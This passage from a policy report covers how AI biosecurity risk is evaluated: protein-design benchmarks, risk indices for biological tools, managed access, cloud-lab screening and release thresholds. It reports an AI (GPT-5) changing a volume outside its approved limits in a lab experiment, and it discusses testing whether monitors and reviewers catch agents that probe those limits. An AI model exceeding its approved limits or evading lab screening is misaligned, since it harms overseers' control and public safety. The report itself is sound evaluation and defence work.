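That last result is slightly worrying because it suggests that an expert's knowledge may give less of an advantage over a novice than expected. But the study had no human participants, and a real expert could notice a bad result and change course, which more detailed instructions can't do.

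The closed models often refused tasks that involved some risk, or their providers' filters blocked the requests. A developer should therefore repeat the tests with a helpful-only model. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a benchmark of how well agents use protein-design tools in a dual-use workflow, could help with that retesting.

A benign experiment at Anthropic went much further. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had run 24-to-48-hour protein-design campaigns against 16 targets, with no human input into the design decisions. The agents researched each target and designed small proteins to attach to it. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14 of 15 targets, which seems to leave one of the 16 out of the count. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but the study hadn't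 been through outside peer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

Anthropic's paper notes that specialised tools can already find working binders for many targets from only tens of designs. An expert using those tools could therefore have succeeded on many targets without Claude, after days of work. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can replace much of the expert's labour and some of the expertise, but much weaker evidence that it can achieve more than an expert using the same tools.

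It also doesn't show what a novice could do, because Anthropic first wrote the working knowledge needed for a design campaign into a single set of instructions, which a novice couldn't have written. But anyone who gets a copy of such instructions can use them. Evaluators should therefore test agents with and without expert-written instructions. A large difference would mean that the instructions need protecting.

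### Can a language model improve on the tool?

The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card includes two tests that address the third question more directly. In the protein-binding test, the model gets five very similar proteins, all designed to attach to the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2 gives all five high confidence scores, but experiments showed that only one binds. The model must identify that protein using predicted structures, a computer and a web browser. Someone who relied on AlphaFold's scores alone would accept all five, so the model needs more than those scores to succeed.

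In the DNA-design test, the model must change a random sequence so that a particular transcription factor binds to it strongly. Transcription factors are proteins that help control which genes are active. To succeed, the model's design must get a better predicted score than one from Ledidi, a simple design method that is free and publicly available.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's level of concern |
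|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding: share of problems solved within four attempts | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| DNA design: share of wins against Ledidi | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

The protein-binding scores are oddly low. Someone who knew that exactly one protein in each set binds, and picked one at random, would be right 20% of the time. With four independent guesses, they would find it 59% of the time, which is above OpenAI's level of concern. OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many of the proteins bind, so that simple tricks won't work.

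The models therefore probably lost many points by naming too many binders, or none. That would count as a failure even if the model could identify the best protein fairly well. A better test might have the model rank all five proteins and measure how often the true binder comes first, compared with 20% by chance. The existing result suggests that these models can't reliably detect AlphaFold's errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they could improve an attacker's choice of which design to try first.

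The contrast with Anthropic's experiment also shows how much the results depend on the task. OpenAI's test requires the model to find the one good design among five that all look promising. In a design campaign, the agent can submit many designs for a target, and one success is enough. A model could do badly on OpenAI's test and still run a successful campaign, because laboratory testing identifies the designs that work.

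The DNA-design test has 550 problems, so the scores mean about 75 wins for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5. Rosalind's extra biology training evidently didn't help here. An attacker gains nothing by replacing Ledidi, a free tool, with a language model that usually does worse. But they could use both, and the test doesn't show whether a model that ran Ledidi and then refined its output would beat Ledidi alone. A tester could find out by giving an agent Ledidi and the same computing budget as Ledidi alone, then comparing their results.

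### Where the 50% level comes from

OpenAI justifies the 50% level for protein binding by pointing out that errors compound. A biological project has many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin it. For simplicity, suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the person gets one try at each.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
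| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 90% makes the whole project about 360 times as likely to succeed. OpenAI therefore expects the danger to change substantially only when the chance of success at each step is fairly high, and it proposes 50% as the point where concern should begin. If every step were as hard as the protein-binding test, this threshold would be cautious, because the whole project would still almost certainly fail at 50% per step.

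OpenAI's 50% level looks less cautious if only one step is hard. If an attacker has a 90% chance at each of the other nine steps, a model that raised the chance at the hard step from 3.13% to 50% would raise the project's chance of success from 1.2% to 19%, making success about 16 times as likely. Whether 50% is a sensible level therefore depends on how many hard steps remain, which has to be determined through threat modeling.

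Retries also raise the odds of success, particularly where experiments are cheap. OpenAI presents the 50% level as a proposal based on a hypothesis, and it seems right to treat it that way.

### Do harmless tests reveal dangerous ability?

Anthropic's tests with RNA sequences and the shell of a harmless virus have a similar purpose. The company counts both as evidence on CB-2 because working out what a sequence does takes scarce expertise, and a lack of such expertise might hold back a team developing a novel weapon.

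An earlier test of this kind, which may not be the same as the RNA test, had a human baseline. The summary page *Dyno Therapeutics* says the test came from a gene-therapy company and used unpublished sequences. The company had also given the task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. *Section 2*, a companion page, reports that Mythos Preview's average score was above the 75th percentile of this group. The comparison is more informative than a score alone, but it covers only one computer task, and the people were not selected for knowledge of weapons.

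Harmless tests are useful because dangerous sequences follow the same biological laws as other sequences. A model that can learn how one protein's sequence affects its function can therefore probably learn this for others. These tests also let researchers publish their methods and check designs in a laboratory.

But a good score on one protein may not carry over even to another harmless one. Lee and colleagues found that how reliably agents completed a task depended on the protein. A tool may also do well on a protein that thousands of laboratories have studied and badly on one with few measurements. A weapon would need several properties at once, but most of these tests measure only one.

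Scoring is another problem, because OpenAI used other AI models to score the DNA designs, and a design that those models score highly may not work in reality. Anthropic's binder experiment was stronger in this respect because laboratories tested the proteins.

Evaluators could use harmless tasks to check how far their tests generalise. They could give the same agents and tools some tasks with plenty of data and some with very little, and see whether scores on the data-rich tasks predict scores on the data-poor ones. If they don't, the scores are poor evidence about dangerous tasks as well. Successful prediction would make the case for relying on harmless tests much stronger, although the step from harmless tasks to dangerous designs would remain untested.

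### Testing where the model and the tool run

The language model and the design tool can have different deployment settings. A hosted agent might run the tool on the provider's servers, where the provider can see each call and its result. A user might also ask a hosted chatbot for advice and run the tool on their own computer, so that the provider sees only the conversation. If both the model and the tool run on the user's computer, neither developer can see how they are used.

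Providers should test safeguards in the setup their customers will use. The Frontier Model Forum recommends different monitoring for agents than for chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code and data access. A provider could test its monitoring by giving an agent a long series of harmless tasks that together imitate a worrying project.

Agents may also weaken restrictions on tools by reproducing parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. The Forum wants developers to test for this. For instance, a tester could give an agent the published description of a closed but harmless tool and compare the agent's reconstruction with the original. If the reconstruction works nearly as well, keeping the original closed gives little protection.

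### How risky are the tools already available?

The most systematic survey is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools. They selected 57 state-of-the-art tools and combined ratings of each one's misuse-relevant abilities with ratings of its maturity and availability. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the total as 1,107, with the same 57 finalists.)

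RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 tools were rated Red, meaning high concern. Another 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

The 23% figure for highly dangerous tools can't be generalized to all biological tools, because the researchers deliberately picked the most advanced ones. The Index is mainly a way to decide which tools need closer testing. Eight tools are few enough for experts to test each one thoroughly, both alone and with an agent.

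Such ratings can go out of date even if the tool never changes, because a tool that only specialists can run becomes usable by many more people once an agent can run it for them. RAND is developing an observatory to keep the assessments current and a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. This figure probably comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a 2025 survey by Villalobos and Atanasov, which found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

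Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of the frontier language models included, 95% had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised models, which works out to about 17 models. Developers reported testing only 2.3% of all the models for dangerous abilities, and about two-thirds of those were frontier language models.

AI systems extracted most of this information from papers, and people checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The survey is therefore unlikely to list many safeguards that models lack, but it could have missed some real ones. Most of the unprotected tools may not need safeguards, so a count of the high-concern tools with working safeguards would be more useful.

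### Does leaving out dangerous data make a tool safe?

Some developers exclude data on dangerous pathogens when they train a tool, as was done for Evo 2, an open-weight model that can design genomes. Scale and researchers from Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the BioRiskEval evaluation to test this approach. They concluded that excluding data is a useful first step but not a complete defence, because some of the unwanted ability can remain or return.

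The researchers also found that Evo 2's abilities were too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. On one task, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real results, where 1 would be perfect. This is reassuring about the model tested, despite its weak safeguard, but the developer of a stronger tool can't rely on the same limits to prevent misuse.

This result is less encouraging than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with language models, in which filtering remained fairly effective despite further training. Biological sequences may be harder to separate because organisms share ancestors. As *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains, a model trained on one set of organisms may acquire abilities that transfer to others.

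The developer of a tool trained on filtered data should test it after realistic adaptation and compare it with an otherwise identical tool trained on all the data. Adaptation is common in this field. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models it covered were existing models that had been trained further.

### Who should get a design tool?

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) proposes matching access to a tool's risk. It also distinguishes downloading a complete model from using it through an API, where the host keeps some control.

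| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

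For level 2 downloads, the host might check an email address and an institutional affiliation. At level 3, it might also check identity documents and look for evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, it would also verify the project, for example through grant documents. GPT-Rosalind's approval process has similar aims but mostly assesses organisations.

Carter and Butchello would raise a tool's risk level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. Their example of a level 2 tool is a general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory. Level 2 seems too lenient if someone could download such a model and adapt it to a more dangerous purpose. The framework would be safer if developers assigned the level after testing what a capable user could adapt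 the model to do.

Providing access through an API can be fairer as well as safer, because a small laboratory may have permission to download a model but lack the computers and expertise to run it. But someone has to pay for the hosting and check the applicants. Universities produce most of these tools, and a research group whose students leave every few years may struggle to run a vetting programme. Carter and Butchello want funders to support shared platforms for this reason. That would be a large change, since Epoch AI found that only 3.8% of the models it surveyed were available solely through an API.

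Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees hoped that an API with basic checks would reduce access by language models and other bots. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that barriers built into the tools don't reliably keep today's AI agents out. Tool hosts therefore need to know who is responsible for an account, even if an agent makes the requests.

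### Tiers for pathogen data

Another option is to restrict the data that developers need to build the riskiest tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools, and RAND's Steph Guerra proposes tiered access to the datasets most relevant to misuse. Most biological data could then stay open, but researchers would have to show who they are, and perhaps why they need the data, to get the most sensitive datasets. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

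Experts suspect that biological models are limited more by data than by computing power, so restricting data could work well. An attacker can rent computers fairly easily, but can't easily repeat years of laboratory measurements. Restrictions would help most with new data, since nobody can take back what people have already downloaded.

The main uncertainty is whether a model needs the restricted data. If it can acquire the same ability from data on distantly related organisms, the restrictions would hinder vaccine researchers without stopping many attackers. Developers could study this with harmless traits by training one model on all the relevant data, a second without the most informative part, and a third without that part or data on close relatives, then adapting each and comparing their predictions. If the second model did nearly as well as the first and the third did much worse, a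 tier that covered only the most informative data would be too narrow.

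## How does access to automated laboratories change the evaluation?

Automated laboratories let people run far more experiments than they could by hand. This could weaken restrictions on biological data, which do little good if an attacker can easily produce the same data. A cloud laboratory runs robotic experiments for remote customers. A language model connected to one can detect a failed experiment and try again, which a chatbot that only answers questions can't do. However, the laboratory's own staff, rules and records might stop a dangerous project even when the model's safeguards don't.

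OpenAI's Critical threshold depends partly on whether a model connected to equipment still needs human help, so testers have to know how much of an automated laboratory's work is done by people.

### From instructions to results

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a customer uses a cloud laboratory. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then specifies the experiment in the provider's software, which turns it into code for the machines. The customer can send in samples or use the provider's materials. While the robots work, the customer can often watch the data arrive and adjust the experiment. At the end, the laboratory returns the data and sometimes ships physical products.

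People still do a lot of the work in automated laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that technicians work alongside the robots and that these laboratories suit experiments that fit an established set of operations. Brockmann and colleagues add that customers need laboratory experience to set a sensible goal and foresee what might go wrong. Someone in the room may also catch a mistake earlier than someone watching remotely.

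Getting access to an automated laboratory is harder than opening a chatbot account. The essay *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* counts only a handful of commercial providers, mainly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own specialised software, and its staff help new customers adapt their experiments to the machines. RAND identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, but the essay suggests that most are internal platforms that outsiders can't use.

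### Advising, writing instructions and running the cycle

A model can work with a laboratory in three ways. It can advise a scientist, who decides what to do. It can write instructions for the machines, which a person then approves or rejects. Or it can run repeated cycles, designing experiments, receiving the results and designing the next ones. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) similarly distinguishes between assistants, agents and hybrid systems that run physical experiments.

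The human uplift trials described earlier are a reasonable way to test a model that advises people. If a model writes instructions that a reviewer must approve, testers need to measure how often it makes mistakes and how often the reviewer catches them. If a model runs repeated cycles of experiments, they also need to measure whether it improves with each round, because its first design may matter much less than what it does after a failure.

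*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) presents an agent that helps scientists write laboratory instructions in ordinary language. The agent produced a valid protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time. But the three laboratories in the study were simulated, and a protocol the software accepts can still fail with real materials.

### Why a second try matters so much

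Suppose a project has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. With one try per step, the project succeeds about 0.1% of the time, as in the earlier example of compounding errors. Now suppose the person can see every failure and try each step up to four times. All four tries fail with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so each step succeeds about 94% of the time. All ten steps then succeed with probability 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52%. The project is more than 500 times as likely to succeed as it was with one try per step, even though each attempt still has a 50% chance of success.

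This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, failures are always visible, the person has the resources for four tries, and a failed try doesn't damage the results of earlier steps. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Situation | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 50% | 0.1% |
| Up to four tries, and every assumption holds | 94% | 52% |
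| Materials run out after two tries | 75% | 6% |
| Four tries, but half of all failures look like successes | 66% | 2% |
| Four tries, but some steps contain a mistake that ruins every try | 74% | 5% |

In the fourth row, the person unknowingly carries a bad result into the next step. In the last row, each step has a one-in-four chance of containing a mistake that repeating the step won't fix. Tries at steps without such a mistake succeed two-thirds of the time, so the chance of success on the first try is still 50%.

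Both problems occurred when OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a laboratory run by Ginkgo, a biotechnology company. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that a small error in code written by GPT-5 caused every mixture it had designed for one plate to contain only two ingredients. None of them worked, and running the same code again wouldn't have helped. In the first round, measurements of identical mixtures varied by more than 40% on some plates, enough to make a poor mixture look like a good one. Ginkgo's staff reduced this variation by changing some of the ingredients' stock solutions.

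Feedback from an automated laboratory helps a model much more if the model can work out why an experiment failed. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes agents that designed experiments to find hidden physical faults, such as liquid left on the walls of a pipette tip. A tester could measure this skill by secretly diluting one harmless ingredient or miscalibrating an instrument, then comparing how quickly an agent and a human expert find the cause.

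The comparison group needs access to the same laboratory. Repeated tries would also help a person without AI, so not all of the jump from 0.1% to 52% is the model's uplift.

### What the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment showed

GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper mixture for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. Over six rounds and six months, it designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. Robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

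The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram in another group's published work. The amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws.

That low error rate excludes designs that a software check had already rejected. The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed because some didn't pass. Ginkgo's staff prepared the materials, loaded the machines and wrote all the instructions for the robots, so GPT-5 only chose which approved ingredients to combine and in what amounts. The headline figures come from follow-up tests in small tubes, which people appear to have run by hand.

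It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. In the fourth round, the researchers gave it internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. At about the same time, they improved the DNA and cell extract used in the mixtures. Results improved sharply, but any of these changes could have been responsible. The experiment also had no comparison group in which a human expert or an ordinary optimisation program used the same laboratory and materials, so we can't say how much GPT-5 added to what the laboratory could already do.

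OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to improve protocols and handle materials. When the researchers used one of the mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test.

For assessing misuse, the experiment is decent evidence that a model can do useful work with thousands of laboratory results when experts have built the workflow and success is easy to measure. The robots could score every mixture quickly and safely because a fluorescent protein glows, but an attacker's hardest problems may have no quick, safe measurement. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 could have set up the workflow, and it falls far short of the unaided cycle described in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI says the results may have implications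 for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework.

### Other models that have directed robots

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two other results that are more direct evidence of practical skill. In ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, every agent tested beat the median human expert at laboratory automation. Scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high also directed a robot that joined pieces of DNA in three laboratory experiments.

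Most novices in the bench trial failed to join DNA by hand, with or without AI. A robot would have done the pipetting for them, but some also chose the wrong materials, which a robot would not have corrected. The o4-mini-high result shows that a model can write working robot code for this task. To find out whether a novice could get the same result, testers would have to let novices choose the materials and set up the robot with the model's help.

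The other experiment, BioMARS, used several AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells and transfer them to fresh containers. The agents wrote the protocol, turned it into robot instructions and looked for errors. The results were comparable to manual work. This is stronger evidence that machines can replace hands-on skill, since growing cells depends on sterile technique. But the procedure was routine, and few attackers would have a system built for it.

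*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that laboratory experiments like these don't establish that an unattended, general-purpose AI scientist exists. It also cites a 2025 study in which models' scores on scientific questions didn't reliably translate into laboratory competence. A developer that wants to know what its model can do with a laboratory will have to connect the model to one and run a harmless project.

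### Testing the laboratory as well as the model

A complete evaluation would follow a harmless project from the customer's application to the returned data. The tester and a few senior people at the laboratory could choose a harmless protein and agree to treat it as forbidden. The laboratory would add it to its watch list without telling the staff who review orders, and the tester would then try to get it made. This would show whether the laboratory's procedures work, but not whether the real watch list covers the right hazards or whether the screening would recognise a dangerous design that nobody had listed.

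Laboratories start by screening the customer. They can test this screening with mock applications, as providers of trusted access can. Brockmann and colleagues doubt how far laboratories could verify a customer's affiliation. They expect such checks to hinder a non-state group more than a state, which could use a real research institute as cover.

Screening orders is a separate task, because a genuine customer can order something dangerous. Platforms such as Emerald check commands against authorised experiments, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026). This can stop unauthorised commands, but an authorised experiment may still be part of a harmful project. Brockmann and colleagues think there are few warning signs when an order contains no listed pathogen, toxin or chemical. The tester should therefore include some harmless orders that look alarming and some "forbidden" ones that look routine, then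 report both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

Human approval also needs its own test. Over six months, GPT-5 designed about 160 mixtures a day for Ginkgo's robots. Nobody could give each one much thought, so the main control was the limited list of ingredients and operations that people had approved in advance. But in one of the two flawed plates, GPT-5 changed a volume it was supposed to leave alone, and the software check didn't catch it. The researchers noticed only after the robots had run the plate, and then fixed the check.

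That mistake was harmless, but a tester could look for similar gaps by having an agent request harmless operations outside its approved limits. Reviewers who check an occasional order carefully may stop doing so when a model sends orders all day. To test this, an evaluator could insert forbidden steps into ordinary plans and measure how many the reviewers catch when they approve ten plans a day, and then a hundred.

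Logs matter because one order may reveal little about a project. Gault (2026), in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, a hackathon prototype, points out that reviewing steps one at a time can miss what the whole experiment would reveal. An automated laboratory records every action, so the evidence is there for a reviewer to find. The tester could spread the forbidden project over several weeks and accounts, and then across two cooperating laboratories. Both laboratories might miss the project if neither sees the other's logs, even if each keeps perfect logs of its own.

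The laboratory also has to act when it finds suspicious work, so the tester should measure how long it takes to stop the robots, whether queued orders still run, and whether data and products still reach the customer. If the model is hosted, the laboratory should know whom to contact at the AI company, since the customer's conversations with the model might explain the orders. If the customer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the laboratory's records may be the only evidence available.

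Nobody seems to have published results from exercises like these. Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some cloud laboratories have begun screening the experiments customers request, but give no figures for how many do so or how well it works. There also appear to be no surveys of what share of laboratories screen customers or orders, and no available detection rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a tool that screens an AI agent's biological designs before anyone makes them, but its developers didn't run a penetration test on a deployed installation, and they left what happens in the laboratory outside its scope. So there is currently no good basis for estimating what share of attempts laboratory screening would stop.

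### Lost barrier or new checkpoint?

Some people worry that cloud laboratories remove the need for equipment and practical skill, two of the main barriers to making biological weapons. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that these laboratories could allow someone to develop parts of a weapon stealthily (Defense One, *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024). An attacker could design an experiment in one country and have robots run it in another. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, warns that current biosecurity policy doesn't address the combination of capable models and remote laboratories.

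The opposite view is that dangerous work is hard to hide in a cloud laboratory. Unlike someone working at home, a customer has to give a name, pay a large bill, discuss the work with engineers and leave a complete record of it. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* predicts that a customer trying to make a pathogen would have some awkward conversations with the provider. It describes contract research organisations, where people do the experiments, as a greater concern because they suit small, unusual projects better than robots do.

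For a lone novice, the second view currently seems closer to the truth, because the price and the set-up process would stop most novices before any screening did. Brockmann and colleagues also expect misuse to be limited mostly to development and testing, since large-scale production would be hard to conceal and turning an agent into a weapon would still be a major obstacle.

The checkpoint is weakest against states and well-funded groups, which could make the best use of the laboratory. They could afford the service and present a plausible research project, and their scientists could answer the engineers' questions. They might also want only measurements, in which case there would be no suspicious product to ship back. Even the sceptical essay accepts that using cloud laboratories to collect data for improving a pathogen is a real risk.

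There is also no checkpoint for people who own the machines. Liquid-handling robots cost around $16,000, and free software can control them. Owners still need someone who understands the biology and can fix hardware problems. A model that got good at diagnosing failures would make the work easier, and no provider would be monitoring it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends independent screening when an AI agent orders synthesis from a cloud laboratory, and warns that securing these laboratories may not be enough if requests can go to unregulated machines elsewhere.

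Cloud laboratories could adopt common checks on customers and orders, as many gene synthesis companies have. The roadmap mentions a proposal for a security consortium to organise this. The consortium would be easier to set up now, with only a handful of commercial providers, than after cheaper competitors appear. The awkward conversations with engineers are unlikely to last, because every provider has a commercial reason to make ordering an experiment as easy as possible. A laboratory that replaces those conversations with an AI agent should first repeat its screening tests.

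## How do test results become a decision about access, and when must the tests be repeated?

Test results are seldom enough to decide who should get a model and on what terms, because the scores have margins of error and nobody can measure how many people will attempt an attack. Developers have two main ways to make this decision. They can set a capability threshold in advance and apply fixed safeguards to any model that reaches it, or they can write an argument that a particular deployment is acceptably safe.

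### A threshold or a written argument?

Thresholds are attractive because a company commits itself before it has a product to sell. But the commitment is weak if the policy doesn't define what counts as reaching the threshold, and companies leave much of that to judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had passed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave one developer only 10% for numerical thresholds because the developer's policy named several tests but no scores that would trigger safeguards.

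Numerical thresholds would help, but the company would still need a rule for uncertain results. Suppose its level of concern on a test is 60, and a model scores 55 with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 8 points. If the errors follow a normal curve, there is about an 11% chance that the model's true score is 60 or higher. The company would add safeguards if its rule is to do so unless it can rule out the danger with 95% confidence, but not if its rule is to wait for proof of danger.

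OpenAI and Anthropic have both added biological safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger. This approach also gives developers a reason to test precisely. If the threshold is 60, a score of 55 with a margin of 2 points is clearly below it, so a more precise test could spare a developer unnecessary safeguards. If the developer instead waits for proof of danger, imprecise tests help it avoid acting, since even a score of 65 with a margin of 8 wouldn't be proof.

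Neither rule helps much if the test measures the wrong thing, and in biology there may be no single threshold to measure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous ability will more likely emerge along a spectrum, because attackers must do physical work and a model can help with that work to different degrees.

With a written argument, often called a safety case, the same uncertainty can lead to different decisions in different settings. An 11% chance that the model is dangerous might be tolerable if only 50 vetted scientists can use it under close monitoring, but intolerable if anyone can download it. A fixed threshold doesn't allow for this difference unless the policy sets a separate level for each setting.

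The argument depends on all of its premises, though. If it has four, each independently 90% likely to be true, there is only a 66% chance that all four are. If any premise is false, the argument no longer justifies the release, although an attack won't necessarily follow. The developer also writes the argument, usually with a launch date approaching. Still, outsiders can challenge a particular premise, which is hard to do when a company says only that its model is below a threshold.

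The two methods work better together because a threshold can determine when a developer has to write an argument, and the argument can determine which deployments are acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome of an attack by the harm that outcome would do, then adding the results. This includes severity, which the formula for comparing settings left out. The estimate is easy to calculate but relies on probabilities that are mostly guesswork.

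### GovAI's proposal to judge each deployment

The most relevant proposal for deployment settings is GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026. It makes seven recommendations, which ask developers to:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
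2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model.
4. Specify how the safeguards must get stronger as uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
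7. Add other oversight if they relax restrictions on the model for those researchers.

The third recommendation would have a large effect on a model like Fable 5.2, because a single verdict covering every way of accessing the model would hide the fact that monitoring is weaker under zero data retention.

The fourth addresses a weakness of thresholds. OpenAI's High level covers everything from a model that barely gives novices meaningful help to one just short of Critical. Using the same safeguards across that range will be too strict for the weakest models or too loose for the strongest.

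GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It therefore sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all these layers to show whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given threat actor. The sketch is preliminary and hasn't been formally peer reviewed. The table shows a possible assessment for an invented model that could help all three actors.

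| Configuration | Lone novice | Trained scientist working alone | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app with classifiers and monitoring | Adequate | Doubtful | Inadequate |
| Vetted access without blocking | Adequate, because the vetting keeps novices out | Depends on monitoring | Inadequate, because a state can set up a real company |
| Downloadable weights | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

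Averaging the layers' scores into one level can hide a weak layer. A service that gets five out of five for its classifiers and one for its account monitoring averages three, the same as a service that gets three for both, but a patient attacker who finds a way past its classifiers would face almost no further resistance. Using the lowest score as the overall level would underrate GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which relies on vetting instead of real-time blocking. It would be better to let testers attack the whole system and base the level mostly on how far they get.

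### What companies leave out of their reports

Outsiders can check a developer's decision only if the developer describes its tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these descriptions, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat each test relates to, how the test works, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions.

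It is particularly important here that developers state the exact version of the model they tested and the safeguards that were active. Anthropic's September system card would have done poorly on the first criterion because it gives conflicting accounts of which version of Mythos 5.1 the company tested.

Under STREAM, developers can leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is a sensible compromise for biology because a full description of a test could be hazardous.

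Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly or fully met the criterion for at least one evaluation. But the reports did much worse on any single evaluation. The best one in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria even partly.

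No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for decisions about access, because there was little point in testing if no result would have changed the decision.

Leaving out a harder version of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. When SecureBio used the test's harder standard format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably saturated, so readers could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

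Similarly, Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

These findings cover three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and later reports may well be better. All three reviewers also helped write the standard. But they chose companies that were already relatively open, so these reports probably weren't the industry's worst.

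STREAM covers how well a developer reports benchmark tests. It does not assess the quality of those tests or cover human studies or red-teaming. A company could meet every STREAM criterion without saying who will get the model. GovAI's third recommendation would address that omission.

### Which duties are binding?

Companies choose whether to follow STREAM, GovAI's recommendations and AEF-1, a standard for outside testing that SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed. To meet AEF-1, SecureBio tests a model in a configuration as close as possible to the one customers will get, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and also asks for a version without safeguards.

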